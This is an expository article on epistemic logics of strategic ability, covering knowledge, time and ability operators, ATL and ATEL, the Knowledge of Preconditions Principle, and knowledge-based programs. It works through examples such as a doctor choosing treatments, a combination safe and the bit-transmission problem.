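# Epistemic logics of strategic ability: specifying and checking what agents know and can enforce

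## States, observations, knowledge and ability

Epistemic logics of strategic ability are formal languages for describing systems in which several agents act. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a robot or a computer process. Formulas in these languages combine statements about what an agent knows, what happens over time, and what an agent or a group can bring about whatever the others do. Someone designing a voting protocol or a team of rescue robots can write a requirement as a formula. A program called a model checker then tests whether a mathematical model of the system satisfies it.

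The logic of knowledge is the oldest part of this field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) traces its modern form to a 1951 work by G.H. von Wright and its standard interpretation to Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. Computer scientists began using the logic of time in 1977, when Amir Pnueli proposed it for specifying systems that react continually to their surroundings. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, by Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, introduced a logic of ability known as ATL and first appeared in a short version in 1997. *Cooperation, Knowledge, and Time* (van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2003) added operators for knowledge to ATL. The combination is called ATEL, alternating-time temporal epistemic logic.

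In 1969, before any logic combined knowledge and ability, the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes wrote that a program that decides what to do by logical inference would require "formalizing concepts of causality, ability, and knowledge".

### The model, and a doctor with two treatments

Every formula is true or false at a state of some model. The usual model is a concurrent game structure, which has these parts:

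- a finite set of agents;
- a set of states, each a complete snapshot of the system at one moment;
- a set of actions, and for each agent at each state a non-empty list of the actions available there;
- a transition function, which takes a state and one action from every agent and returns exactly one next state.

The structure is called "concurrent" because all agents choose at the same moment. Turn-based games are a special case in which every agent except the one whose turn it is has only one action, to pass. The designer also lists some basic propositions and the states at which each is true, so that a language can be used to describe the structure.

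To represent what agents can observe, the model also needs an indistinguishability relation for each agent. The relation for agent a, written ~a, links two states when they look the same to a. *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* (Jamroga, 2015) adds the condition that an agent must have the same actions available in any two states it cannot tell apart. Otherwise, the agent could tell the states apart by checking which actions were available.

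Jamroga illustrates the idea with a man in a shooting gallery who knows that a rubber duck is in one of two cells. He can shoot left, shoot right or look first. A footnote gives a medical version, in which a doctor has two treatments for a patient whose symptoms fit two diseases, and can order a blood test. If we add that the wrong treatment harms the patient, the doctor's situation has six states.

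| State | True there | States that look the same to the doctor | Actions and where they lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | sick-A | A, B | treat-A → Cured; treat-B → Harmed; test → RA |
| B | sick-B | A, B | treat-A → Harmed; treat-B → Cured; test → RB |
| RA | sick-A | RA only | return → A |
| RB | sick-B | RB only | return → B |
| Cured | cured | Cured only | wait → Cured |
| Harmed | harmed | Harmed only | wait → Harmed |

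The patient has disease A in state A and disease B in state B. The test result puts the doctor in RA or RB, which she can tell apart, but the only action there is to go back to A or B, where the two cases again look alike. The doctor is the only agent, so her difficulty comes entirely from not knowing whether she is in A or B.

### Knowledge

The formula K_a φ means that agent a knows φ. It is true at a state q exactly when φ is true at every state q′ that a cannot distinguish from q (q ~a q′). At state A, the doctor d cannot rule out B, where sick-A is false, so K_d sick-A is false at A. She does know that the patient has one of the two diseases. K_d(sick-A ∨ sick-B) is true at A because the disjunction is true at both A and B. At RA, which she can distinguish from every other state, K_d sick-A is true.

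It becomes false again when she returns to A. The relation in the table compares single states, so it captures what the doctor can tell from her present observation but not anything she might remember. A designer can include memory either by linking whole histories instead of states or by building the memory into the agent's local state, which contains everything the agent has available when it chooses an action. Two states of the system are then indistinguishable to an agent exactly when its local state is the same in both.

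Having the same local state is an equivalence relation, which means it is reflexive (every state is related to itself), symmetric (if q is related to q′, then q′ is related to q) and transitive (if q is related to q′ and q′ to q″, then q is related to q″). The standard logics assume that every ~a has these three properties, which gives the system called S5. In S5, whatever an agent knows is true, an agent that knows something knows that it knows it, and an agent that does not know something knows that it does not. This is an idealisation, and philosophers dispute the last principle in particular.

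With several agents, formulas can nest. K_a K_b φ means that a knows that b knows φ. Three further operators describe the knowledge of a group. (The subscript A in them stands for any set of agents and has nothing to do with the doctor's state A.) van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015), in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, define each by building a new relation out of the individual ones and then applying the same clause as for K:

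- Mutual knowledge, E_A φ: everyone in A knows φ. The relation is the union of the members' relations, so φ must hold at every state that at least one member considers possible.
- Common knowledge, C_A φ: everyone in A knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The relation links two states whenever a chain of steps leads from one to the other, each step joining two states that some member cannot tell apart.
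- Distributed knowledge, D_A φ: the group would know φ if its members pooled what they know. The relation is the intersection, so φ must hold at every state that no member can rule out.

For any member a of the group, C_A φ implies E_A φ, which implies K_a φ, which implies D_A φ. None of these implications holds in reverse if the group has two or more members.

An example from Jamroga shows how the operators differ. Two robots push a carriage around a ring with three positions, 0, 1 and 2. Robot 1 senses only the colour of the floor and cannot tell position 0 from position 2. Robot 2 senses only the floor's texture and cannot tell 0 from 1. When the carriage is at 0, neither robot knows where it is, but they have distributed knowledge of its position because 0 is the only position that both consider possible. When the carriage is at 2, both robots know that it is not at 1, but this is not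 common knowledge. Robot 1 considers 0 possible, and at 0 robot 2 would consider 1 possible, so robot 1 cannot be sure that robot 2 has ruled out position 1.

Common knowledge is hard to reach by sending messages. In an example from van Ditmarsch and colleagues, Ann emails Bob the date of a dinner. Once Bob has read the message, he knows the date and knows that Ann knows it, but Ann does not know that he has read it. If he replies and Ann reads the reply, she knows that he knows, but he does not know that his reply arrived. Each message adds one layer of knowledge, but the next is still missing. This matters if the two will act only when each is certain that the other will. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues suggest talking by phone instead.

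### Time

A path is an infinite sequence of states, each of which follows from the one before by some combination of the agents' actions. Four operators describe what happens along it:

- X φ (next): φ holds at the second state of the path.
- F φ (eventually): φ holds at some state of the path, the present one included.
- G φ (always): φ holds at every state from the present one on.
- φ U ψ (until): ψ holds at some state, and φ holds at every state before that one.

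Many paths usually start from one state, because the agents could act in many ways. Computation tree logic (CTL) therefore puts a quantifier, either ∀ ("on every path from here") or ∃ ("on at least one path from here"), in front of each temporal operator. (Many papers write A and E instead, which are easy to confuse with the operators for groups.) At the doctor's state A, ∃F cured is true, since treat-A leads to Cured, and ∃F harmed is also true. The formula ∀F cured is false, because the doctor might give the wrong treatment or might keep ordering the test forever and never treat the patient.

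The operators for time and knowledge combine freely. For example, ∃F K_d sick-A is true at state A because the doctor may come to know the disease by testing. She can treat at A, where she does not know the disease, but not at RA, the only state where she does.

In CTL, a designer can require that something must happen or that it may happen, but cannot express who has control over it. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge observe that logics of this family "have no notion of agency". Suppose a pharmacist joins the doctor's model and has to release every drug before the doctor can use it. The formula ∃F cured is still true at state A, because on some path the pharmacist releases the right drug and the doctor gives it. But the doctor can no longer cure anyone without the pharmacist's help.

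Alur and colleagues found this gap in a real specification. Engineers had checked the memory-sharing protocol for the processors of a machine called Gigamax, and one requirement was that no processor should ever be permanently blocked from a memory cell. The CTL version required that, from every reachable state, processor a reads the cell on some path and writes to it on some path. That condition holds even if a gets access only when every other processor cooperates, which Alur and colleagues call "collaborative possibility". The engineers' informal requirement was the stronger "adversarial possibility", that processor a can get access no matter what the other processors do.

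The word "can" is ambiguous in the same way. Jamroga considers the requirement that a voter can vote and can refrain from voting. On one reading, both outcomes are possible, which the CTL formula ∃F voted ∧ ∃G ¬voted expresses. This formula would be true of a system in which an official decides whose ballots to accept. On the other reading, the voter decides which outcome occurs, and no CTL formula expresses that.

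### Ability

ATL replaces the path quantifiers with the ability modality ⟨⟨A⟩⟩. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ means that the agents in group A have a joint strategy that guarantees φ eventually holds, whatever the agents outside the group do. Alur and colleagues explain the modality as a game in which, at each step, a protagonist chooses the actions of everyone in A and an antagonist chooses the actions of everyone else. The protagonist wins if the resulting path has the required property, and the formula is true if the protagonist has a winning strategy.

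The exact definition takes three steps. A strategy for one agent is a function that assigns an available action to every history, a history being the finite sequence of states up to now. A joint strategy for A gives one strategy to each member. The outcomes of a joint strategy from a state q are all the paths that can occur when the members of A follow it from q and the other agents choose any available actions at each step. Then:

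- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ is true at q if A has a joint strategy such that, on every outcome from q, φ holds at the second state.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G φ is true at q if A has a joint strategy such that, on every outcome from q, φ holds at every state.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ φ U ψ is true at q if A has a joint strategy such that, on every outcome from q, ψ holds at some state and φ holds at every state before it.

The clause for F follows from that for U, because F φ means "true until φ". CTL is a special case. If the group is empty, nobody follows a strategy and the outcomes are all the paths from q, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ is the quantifier ∀. If the group contains every agent, its joint strategy determines a single path, so the modality is ∃.

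A strategy counts only if it guarantees success against every combination of the others' actions, however far-fetched. The basic language has no probabilities or degrees of success. Jamroga describes this as worst-case analysis with only two results, winning and losing.

The carriage example shows that a group can enforce outcomes that its members cannot enforce alone. Suppose that each robot can push or wait. If only robot 1 pushes, the carriage moves clockwise, from 0 to 1 to 2 and back to 0. If only robot 2 pushes, it moves the other way, and if both push or both wait, it stays where it is. From position 0, robot 1 cannot guarantee that the carriage ever reaches position 1, because robot 2 might always choose the same action as robot 1, which would keep the carriage still. Robot 1 can guarantee that the carriage never reaches position 1 by waiting at 0 and pushing at 2. Together, the robots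 can move the carriage to any position.

A group's inability to enforce an outcome also does not mean that the remaining agents can prevent it. Robot 1 cannot make the carriage stay at 0 for the next step, since robot 2 may choose a different action, and robot 2 cannot make it leave, since robot 1 may choose the same action. Both ⟨⟨1⟩⟩X pos0 and ⟨⟨2⟩⟩X ¬pos0 are therefore false.

Robot 1's strategy for avoiding position 1 requires it to wait at 0 and push at 2, but it cannot tell those two positions apart. The definition does not rule this strategy out, because the clauses for ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ do not use the relations ~a. They assume perfect information, meaning that every agent always sees the whole current state. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge kept these clauses when they added knowledge to the language.

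In the doctor example, the formula ⟨⟨d⟩⟩X cured is true at state A, because a strategy that picks treat-A there cures the patient in one step. It is also true at state B, because of treat-B. Since the formula holds at every state the doctor considers possible, K_d⟨⟨d⟩⟩X cured is true at A, so by these definitions she knows that she can cure the patient at once. But no single treatment works in both states, and she cannot tell which one she is in. To rule out such results, later logics count only uniform strategies, which pick the same action in all situations the agent cannot tell apart.

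## What an agent must know before it acts

A hospital might require its doctors to give treat-A only to patients with disease A. If a doctor cannot tell disease A from disease B and gives treat-A to patients with A, she will also give it to patients with B and break the rule. So although the rule doesn't mention knowledge, she must know that a patient has disease A to use the treatment without breaking it. Moses (2016) proves in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* that this holds for a wide class of agents and rules, a result he calls the Knowledge of Preconditions Principle.

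### The principle and its proof

Moses describes a system R as the set of all runs that can occur. A run is a complete history, which gives the state of the whole system at times 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a point is a particular time in a particular run. K_i has the same meaning as before, but it now applies to points. Agent i cannot tell two points apart when its local state is the same at both.

The theorem needs two more definitions:

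- ψ is a necessary condition for agent i to do α in R if ψ is true at every point of R at which i does α.
- α is a conscious action for i in R if i's local state settles whether i does α. At any two points where i has the same local state, it does α at both or at neither.

If an agent, such as a cash machine, follows a deterministic program and can move at every time step, all its actions are "conscious" in the sense used here, which has nothing to do with awareness.

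The principle is then: if α is a conscious action for i in R, and ψ is a necessary condition for i to do α, then K_i ψ is also a necessary condition for i to do α. The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose that i does α at some point p without knowing ψ.
2. By the definition of knowledge, there is a point p′ in R where i has the same local state as at p and ψ is false.
3. Since α is conscious, i also does α at p′.
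4. So i does α at a point where ψ is false, which means that ψ was not a necessary condition after all.

For the doctor, p is a visit to state A and p′ a visit to state B. If her local state is only her present observation, it is the same on every visit to A or B, even just after a test. A doctor without memory who chooses deterministically can therefore obey the hospital's rule only by never giving treat-A. If her local state also includes the last test result, she can order the test, read the result at RA, return to A knowing the disease, and treat it.

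The principle restricts when an agent may act but does not guarantee that the agent ever will, so a doctor who never treats anyone also obeys it. Moses gives the example of a bank whose machines may pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. When a machine loses contact with the bank, it has to refuse Alice, who has plenty, because its local state would be the same if her account were empty.

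### What a designer can do with it

Specifications usually restrict actions without mentioning knowledge. By the principle, for each such restriction the designer must get the necessary information to the agent and make sure the agent detects that it has that information.

Whether an agent has the information it needs depends on the whole system. In one of Moses's examples, four agents in a row each hold a number, and agent 1 must print the largest number and nothing else. Agent 1 holds 75, and agent 2 reports that it holds 100. If agent 3 might hold 150, agent 1 does not yet know the maximum. But if the agents report in turn from the far end of the row, each passing on the larger of its own number and the one it received, a single message of "100" is enough. If agent 1 thinks there might be a fifth agent, even knowing all four numbers is not enough.

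Agent 1 can also learn from silence. Suppose all the agents start at time 0, each forwards a number only if it is larger than any it has already sent, and each message takes one time step. If agent 1 also knows that no agent is more than three steps away, and it has heard of nothing above 100 by time 3, it knows that 100 is the maximum.

This dependence on R also makes it easy to attribute too much knowledge to an agent. If a designer's model omits every run in which a patient has disease B, the doctor "knows" which disease the patient has without a test, and applying the principle does not reveal the omission.

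The principle also helped produce a better algorithm. In the consensus problem, agents must agree on 0 or 1 even though some of them may fail. Moses reports that he, Armando Castañeda and Yannai Gonczarowski first used the principle to derive a rule for choosing 0: roughly, an agent chooses 0 when it knows that some agent started with 0. They then fixed that rule and applied the principle again to derive a rule for choosing 1, which requires an agent to know that nobody knows that some agent started with 0. No other protocol always decides at least as fast as theirs and sometimes faster.

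### Actions that the local state does not settle

Step 3 of the proof fails if whether an agent acts depends partly on something outside its local state. Suppose the doctor orders drug A for every patient, and a pharmacist who has seen the blood tests releases it only for those with disease A. Only patients with disease A then get the drug, although the doctor did not know their disease when she ordered it. Her local state determines whether she orders the drug but not whether the patient gets it. The principle does apply to the pharmacist, who knows that the patient has disease A when he releases the drug.

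In *Tractable Multiagent Planning for Epistemic Goals*, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2002) examined a model with the same feature, in which an eastbound and a westbound train share a tunnel with room for only one. A controller turns one train's light green only if the other's is red, and a waiting train may enter on green. Using a model checker, they confirmed that a train in the tunnel knows that the other train is not there. They also concluded that a train outside the tunnel never knows this, which would include a train about to enter. That seems to contradict the principle, since a train may enter only if the tunnel is clear. The apparent contradiction arises because the formulas they checked describe a train only by whether it is in the tunnel, not by the colour of its light, so the train's local state does not determine whether it enters. If we add the colour to the local state, a train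 facing a green light does know that the tunnel is clear.

An agent can learn about its situation from which actions it controls. If the doctor can see which drugs the pharmacist has released, she learns the disease. *I Would If I Could* (2026) describes two robots that have to reach Bob's room. An administrator gives one robot the right to use an action only in states outside that room, and tells it this condition. This robot can now work out where the pair are. The other still does not know whether to go left or right, so they cannot be sure of reaching the room in one step. They can be sure if the administrator narrows the condition to a single state and tells both robots.

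An action chosen at random also fails the definition of "conscious", but random choice rarely helps an ignorant agent obey a strict rule. Suppose the doctor tosses a coin and gives treat-A on heads. Her local state before the toss does not determine what she does. But if the coin is independent of the disease, R contains a run in which the patient has disease B and the coin lands heads, and she breaks the rule in that run. She could obey the rule without knowing the disease only if the coin never landed heads for a patient with disease B, and then the coin would carry the information she lacks.

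A similar failure can occur in an asynchronous system, where an agent may not get to move at every step and so may have the same local state at two points but act at only one of them. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022) uses the principle for deterministic protocols, with the proviso that a process repeats its action in the same local state whenever it is active. Moses notes that the theorem as stated does not cover asynchronous systems or nondeterministic protocols, but that variants of it do.

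### Acting in order and acting together

When one agent's action is a condition for another's, applying the principle repeatedly gives nested knowledge requirements. Suppose a doctor may prescribe drug A only if the patient was admitted with disease A. The pharmacist may dispense it only after the doctor has prescribed it, and the nurse may give it only after the pharmacist has dispensed it. By the principle, the nurse must know that the pharmacist has acted. The pharmacist could act only if he knew that the doctor had acted, and the doctor could act only if she knew why the patient was admitted. The nurse must therefore know that the pharmacist knows that the doctor knows that the patient was admitted with disease A.

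In Moses's general theorem, agents 1 to k act in a fixed order and ψ is a necessary condition for the first action. The j-th agent can then act only if K_j K_{j−1} … K_1 ψ is true. The theorem has three assumptions:

- Every action in the sequence is conscious.
- Each agent remembers having acted, for which one bit of memory is enough. Otherwise the doctor might have forgotten the case by the time the nurse acts.
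- ψ stays true once it is true. "The patient was admitted with disease A" does, but "the patient has disease A" may not.

This knowledge is necessary but may not be sufficient. The pharmacist might learn from the laboratory that the doctor has read the test result, and so know that she knows the disease, before she has written the prescription. He would then be too early if he dispensed the drug immediately. Nested knowledge is sufficient when every agent acts as soon as it has the required knowledge.

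Moses also describes how agents can acquire such knowledge. K. Mani Chandy and Jayadev Misra showed in 1986 that, in asynchronous systems, an agent can gain nested knowledge of a new fact only through a chain of messages that passes through the agents in order. Agents that must act in a fixed order therefore need such a chain in these systems. Agents with clocks and known limits on delivery times can gain the knowledge in other ways.

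Simultaneous conscious actions require common knowledge of their necessary conditions. Moses calls a set of actions simultaneous if each is a necessary condition for all the others. Suppose that Ann's and Bob's actions are simultaneous and conscious, and that ψ is a necessary condition for Ann's. Bob acts only when Ann does, so ψ is necessary for his action too, and by the principle so is K_Bob ψ. Ann acts only when Bob does, so K_Bob ψ is necessary for her action, and by the principle so is K_Ann K_Bob ψ. Repeating the argument gives every further level of nested knowledge, so Ann and Bob can act only if ψ is common knowledge between them.

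One such task is the firing squad problem. Any member of a group may receive a "go" signal, after which all members must fire at the same moment, and nobody may fire unless a member has received the signal. In practice, "firing" might be a simultaneous change to several copies of a database. The theorem implies that the group can fire only once it is common knowledge that a signal has arrived.

If messages can get lost, no number of them creates common knowledge, as Ann and Bob's emails in the previous section suggest. A protocol under which the agents sometimes fire then cannot guarantee that they always fire together. In *Probably Approximately Knowing*, Zamir and Moses (2020) therefore consider a weaker requirement for two agents, Alice and Bob: when Alice fires, Bob must fire at the same moment with probability at least 0.95. The network loses each message with probability 0.1. If Alice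 has the signal to fire, she sends Bob two messages and fires two steps later, whatever she hears from him. Bob fires if he receives at least one message, which happens with probability 0.99. Otherwise he sends back "No".

The protocol meets the requirement. But in 0.9 per cent of the runs in which Alice fires, both her messages get lost and Bob's "No" arrives, so she fires even though she is certain that he will not. Her action is conscious, but it no longer strictly requires Bob to fire. A requirement that allows exceptions sets how strongly Alice must believe, on average, that Bob is firing, but not what she must know.

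### Knowing enough to open a safe

The principle identifies knowledge that an agent cannot act without. Someone making a plan also needs to know what knowledge is enough to carry it out. Researchers in artificial intelligence have studied this question since 1969, often with the example of a combination safe.

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, began with a safe that opens with a key. A person who is at the safe and has a key that fits can open it. A combination safe needs no key and opens for anyone who dials the right number, but a person cannot carry out the strategy "dial the combination" without knowing the combination. McCarthy and Hayes found the same difficulty in the word "can". A man cannot dial the President's secret telephone number, because he does not know it, but he could dial those particular digits.

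McCarthy and Hayes solved this by adding a term for a person's idea of the combination. Anyone can dial their own idea of it, and the safe opens if the idea is correct. They admitted that this was clumsy, because telephone numbers and anything else people can have ideas about would each need a separate term. They could not use one general term for "p's idea of x", because their logic lets equal expressions replace each other. If two safes happened to have the same combination, a person's idea of one safe's combination would have to be the same as their idea of the other's.

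Moore (1980) raised a further objection in *Reasoning about Knowledge and Action*. If the combination is 11L-22R-33L, anyone who understands dials can dial 11L-22R-33L, and doing so opens the safe. By McCarthy and Hayes's argument, every such person can open it, whether or not they know the combination. Moore instead proposed the general principle that a person can achieve a goal by an action if they know that the action would achieve it and know which action it is. Someone may know that dialling the combination would open the safe without knowing which dial movements to make. The principle also explains why telephoning someone requires knowing their number and why pushing a block to a place requires knowing where the place is.

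Moore also analysed how an agent gets the knowledge it lacks. To tell from red litmus paper that a solution is acidic, an agent must know that somebody has just dipped the paper in that solution and how the paper's colour depends on acidity. The doctor's model assumes the equivalent knowledge about her blood test, since she can tell RA from RB and the test leads to RA only from A.

Later work divided "knowing which action" into parts. Building on Leora Morgenstern's analysis, Lochbaum requires in *The Use of Knowledge Preconditions in Language Processing* that an agent have a recipe for the action and be able to identify the things it involves. In a dialogue about repairing an air compressor, the apprentice asks how to remove the flywheel because he has no recipe, and then where the second screw is because he cannot identify it. What counts as identifying something depends on the purpose.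 A postal address is enough for sending John a letter, but a visitor may do better with "the only yellow house on Cherry Street".

ATEL made it possible to write such conditions as formulas about ability. van der Hoek and Wooldridge tried several for the safe. Let key mean that the combination is a particular number s, and let a be the person who wants to open the safe. Their first attempt at a necessary condition was:

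⟨⟨a⟩⟩F open → K_a key

If a can eventually open the safe, a knows the combination now. This is too strong, because a might be able to look the number up tomorrow and open the safe then. Similarly, a doctor who remembers test results can eventually cure the patient without knowing the disease today. The first repair replaces "eventually" with "next":

⟨⟨a⟩⟩X open → K_a key

Now a needs the knowledge only when about to open the safe. If the formula holds at every state of the model, it does the job. At a single state, however, it gives no information about what a must know in order to open the safe the day after tomorrow. A third version covers the time in between:

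(¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩X open) U K_a key

Until a knows the combination, a is unable to open the safe at the next step. With "until" defined as in ATL, this also implies that a will learn the combination some day, which a designer may not want to require. Nor does it follow from the formula that a can open the safe after learning the combination. For that van der Hoek and Wooldridge needed a sufficient condition:

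K_a key → ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F open

This one assumes that the knowledge does not go out of date. If the owner may change the combination before a reaches the safe, knowing today's number does not guarantee success. They offered a version with X in place of F as more cautious, since it relies on the knowledge for only one step. But it makes a stronger claim about a's ability. It is false of someone who knows the combination and is a day's journey from the safe, while the version with F may be true of that person. Their last formula makes the time limit explicit:

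K_a key → ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(⟨⟨a⟩⟩X open) U ¬key

It is meant to express that, if a knows the combination, a can open the safe for as long as the combination stays the same. Here too "until" is too strong, because it requires a to have a strategy that guarantees that the combination eventually changes. A weaker "until", which allows the combination never to change, would express the intended condition.

The formulas for necessary knowledge also conflict with ATEL's definition of ability, for the same reason that the doctor counts as able to cure her patient at once. In a model where anyone standing at the safe can dial any number, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X open is true even if a does not know the combination. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge identified the missing restriction to uniform strategies but found no ATEL formula that expresses it.

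## Programs that test what the agent knows

By the Knowledge of Preconditions Principle, a doctor who may give treat-A only to patients with disease A must know that her patient has it. A designer can write this knowledge into her program directly: "if you know that the patient has disease A, give treat-A". Fagin, Halpern, Moses and colleagues (1997), in *Knowledge-based programs*, studied programs of this kind, whose instructions have the form

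if K_i φ then do α

where i is the agent running the program. At each step the agent does an action whose test is true. If several tests are true, it may do any of the corresponding actions, and if none is true, it does nothing.

The doctor's program for the bedside (states A and B) has three instructions:

- if K_d sick-A, do treat-A;
- if K_d sick-B, do treat-B;
- otherwise, do test.

She has only one action in every other state, so the program can omit those states. It also does not specify how she learns what the disease is.

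### From knowledge tests to an ordinary program

An ordinary program tests only the agent's local state, such as a thermometer reading. The result of a knowledge test also depends on which runs are possible. In *A Note on Knowledge-Based Programs and Specifications*, Halpern considers the instruction "if K(x=0), add 1 to y" for an agent that sees y but not x. Suppose that y starts at 0 and x never changes. The agent's local state at the start is then the same whatever x is, but its action depends on which values x can have. If x can have any value, the agent never knows that x is 0, so it never acts. If x is 0 in every possible run, the agent knows this and adds 1 to y at every step.

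This makes the meaning of such a program circular. What the agent does depends on what it knows, what it knows depends on which runs can occur, and which runs can occur depends on what it does. A computer therefore cannot simply execute a knowledge-based program. The program is a specification, which an ordinary program may or may not implement. To check whether an ordinary program P implements it:

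1. Generate R(P), the set of all runs that can occur when the agents follow P.
2. Evaluate the knowledge tests in R(P).
3. For each local state that occurs in R(P), list the actions whose tests are true.
4. Compare this list with the actions that P allows in that local state. P is an implementation if the two agree everywhere.

In symbols, P is an implementation if, for every agent i and every local state ℓ of i that occurs in R(P),

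P_i(ℓ) = {α : the test for α is true at ℓ in R(P)}.

This is a fixed-point equation: using P to evaluate the tests gives back P itself.

The result for the doctor depends on her memory. *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2013) distinguishes three kinds of local state: the current observation alone, the current observation with the time, and the full sequence of observations so far (perfect recall).

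Suppose the doctor can use only her current observation and a new patient may have either disease. As in the previous section, she then never knows the disease at the bedside, so the program requires her to test on every visit. The only implementation tests forever, neither harming nor curing the patient. Adding a clock makes no difference, because at time 2 she is back at the bedside whichever disease the patient has.

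With perfect recall, she tests at time 0, reads the result at time 1 and returns at time 2 still knowing which disease the patient has. The program then requires the matching treatment, so the patient is cured at time 3.

### Programs with no implementation or several

Each version of the doctor's program has exactly one implementation, but this is not true of all knowledge-based programs. Consider an agent with one variable x, which starts at 0. The agent's local state is the value of x, and nothing else can change x. Here are two possible programs:

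- if K(G x=0), set x to 1;
- if K(F x=1), set x to 1.

When x is 0, an ordinary program must either leave it alone or set it to 1. The table shows the result of both tests for each choice.

| Ordinary program | The only run | K(G x=0) at the start | K(F x=1) at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| leave x alone | 0, 0, 0, … | true, so the agent should set x to 1: conflict | false, so it should leave x alone: agreement |
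| set x to 1 | 0, 1, 1, … | false, so the agent should leave x alone: conflict | true, so it should set x to 1: agreement |

The program with the test K(G x=0) has no implementation, because the agent would have to change x exactly when x never changes. Van der Meyden gives an equivalent example in his lecture *Knowledge-Based Programs*. The program with the test K(F x=1) has two implementations. Knapp, Mühlberger and Reus (2023) call such programs "self-fulfilling" in *Interpreting Knowledge-based Programs (Extended Version with Proofs)*.

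A sensible instruction can fail in the same way as K(G x=0). Suppose a channel may lose messages, but a message sent again and again eventually arrives. A designer might write "if you do not know that the receiver will eventually get the message, send it". A sender that keeps sending knows from the start that the message will arrive, so by this instruction it should not send. But if it never sends, the message never arrives. The designer wants the sender to stop once the message would arrive even without further sending. Halpern and Moses (2003), in *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming*, let programs express such conditions by adding statements about what would happen if the agent acted differently.

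Tests about the present can also allow several implementations. In an example from van der Meyden's lecture, a robot must halt at position 2, 3 or 4. Suppose that it starts at position 0 and that its surroundings keep moving it forward, at most one position at a time, until it halts. Its sensor may be wrong by one position in either direction, and its local state is the current reading. The program is "if you know that you are at 2, 3 or 4, halt". It has at least two implementations:

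- Halt only on a reading of 3. The robot can then pass position 4 without halting, because the sensor may never read 3. Since position 5 is reachable, a reading of 4 does not rule it out, and the robot is right not to halt on that reading.
- Halt on a reading of 3, 4 or 5. At position 4 the sensor must give one of these readings, so the robot never gets further. A reading of 5 therefore means that it is at position 4, and the robot is right to halt.

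Neither implementation halts in the wrong place, but only the one that also halts on 4 and 5 is sure to halt. So a designer who has proved a knowledge-based program safe may still have to choose among its implementations.

### When there is exactly one

Van der Meyden states conditions under which exactly one system of runs fits a knowledge-based program:

- The tests contain no temporal operators.
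- Whenever an agent does not know a fact that the program tests, some point no later in time shows why: the agent has the same local state there, and the fact is false.
- Every finite history that the agents can produce is the beginning of some complete run that the model allows.

The condition about earlier points always holds if the agents know the time, because they can then confuse a point only with other points at the same time. An agent with perfect recall that makes one observation per step also knows the time, because it can count its observations.

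Under these conditions, we can construct the system one step at a time. The initial states determine which tests are true at time 0, the tests determine the actions, the actions determine what is possible at time 1, and so on. Nothing that happens later can change the result of an earlier test. If the robot has a clock, for example, this construction gives the implementation that halts on 3, 4 or 5. No robot can be at position 5 before one has left position 4, and any robot at position 4 knows enough to halt.

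These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Knapp and colleagues describe an agent that sees neither x nor a clock. Starting from x=0, it makes one move using one of three instructions: set x to 3 if it knows that x is not 1, set x to 2 if it knows that x is not 3, or set x to 1 unconditionally. Since x can become 1, the agent never knows that x is not 1, so it cannot set x to 3. It therefore knows that x is not 3 and can set x to 2, which leaves only one solution. They automated this reasoning by working out in turn what must be reachable and what cannot be. For some programs, the method leaves part of the behaviour undecided.

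Even when a program has only one implementation, giving the agents more information at the start can change what they do. If the hospital admits only patients with disease A, the doctor already knows the disease and treats it without a test. A designer who had proved that the doctor always tests before treating could no longer rely on that proof. With an ordinary program, admitting fewer kinds of patient removes some runs but adds none, so whatever was true of every run remains true.

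The computer scientist Beverly Sanders considered this behaviour of knowledge-based programs counterintuitive. Halpern replied that it correctly reflects how agents learn, and gave a puzzle as an example. Some children have mud on their foreheads, and each child can see every forehead but its own. Their father tells them that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether they know that they are muddy themselves. All the muddy children eventually work it out from the others' answers. But if the father instead says that child 1 is muddy, child 1 answers "yes" at once, whether or not the others are muddy. The others learn nothing from this answer, so the other muddy children never find out that they are muddy.

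### Deriving a protocol for sending one bit

The bit-transmission problem shows how a designer gets from knowledge tests to an ordinary protocol. A sender S has to get one bit, 0 or 1, to a receiver R, but the channel may lose messages in either direction. Write K_R(bit) for "R knows whether the bit is 0 or 1". Knapp and colleagues give this program:

- S: if ¬K_S K_R(bit), send the bit.
- R: if K_R(bit) and ¬K_R K_S K_R(bit), send an acknowledgement.

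Three observations let us replace the tests with conditions on local states. First, R does not know the bit until a copy arrives, and knows it from then on. Second, R therefore never acknowledges before it has the bit, so S knows that R knows the bit once an acknowledgement arrives. Before then, S cannot rule out that the channel has lost every copy. Third, R never learns whether an acknowledgement has arrived, so K_R K_S K_R(bit) is never true.

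In the resulting protocol, S keeps sending the bit until it receives an acknowledgement, and R keeps sending acknowledgements once it has the bit. The agents in this model have no clock, but the program still has only one implementation because the condition about earlier points holds.

The same knowledge-based program can give different protocols in different settings. Halpern describes a network in which one process has a value that all the others need. The program has each process that knows the value send it to each neighbour, unless it knows the neighbour already has it. If each message lists the processes that have already received the value, a process can skip any neighbours on the list. If messages may get lost, a process sends the value repeatedly until it knows the neighbour has it.

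S can interpret an acknowledgement only because it knows R's program. If R might send acknowledgements at random, S would learn nothing from receiving one. The definition of implementation makes the program common knowledge, because it evaluates knowledge only over runs in which everyone follows the program. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) proves that, in a consensus problem with two agents, one agent's choice of value can be common knowledge only if that agent's strategy is too.

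In some logics, the assumption is part of the knowledge operator. *Self-Correcting Gossip Protocols* (2026) concerns agents who exchange secrets by phone, where a call may transmit a secret wrongly. It suggests an operator for what an agent knows assuming that at most a given number of errors have occurred. If more have occurred, what the agent "knows" in this sense may be false.

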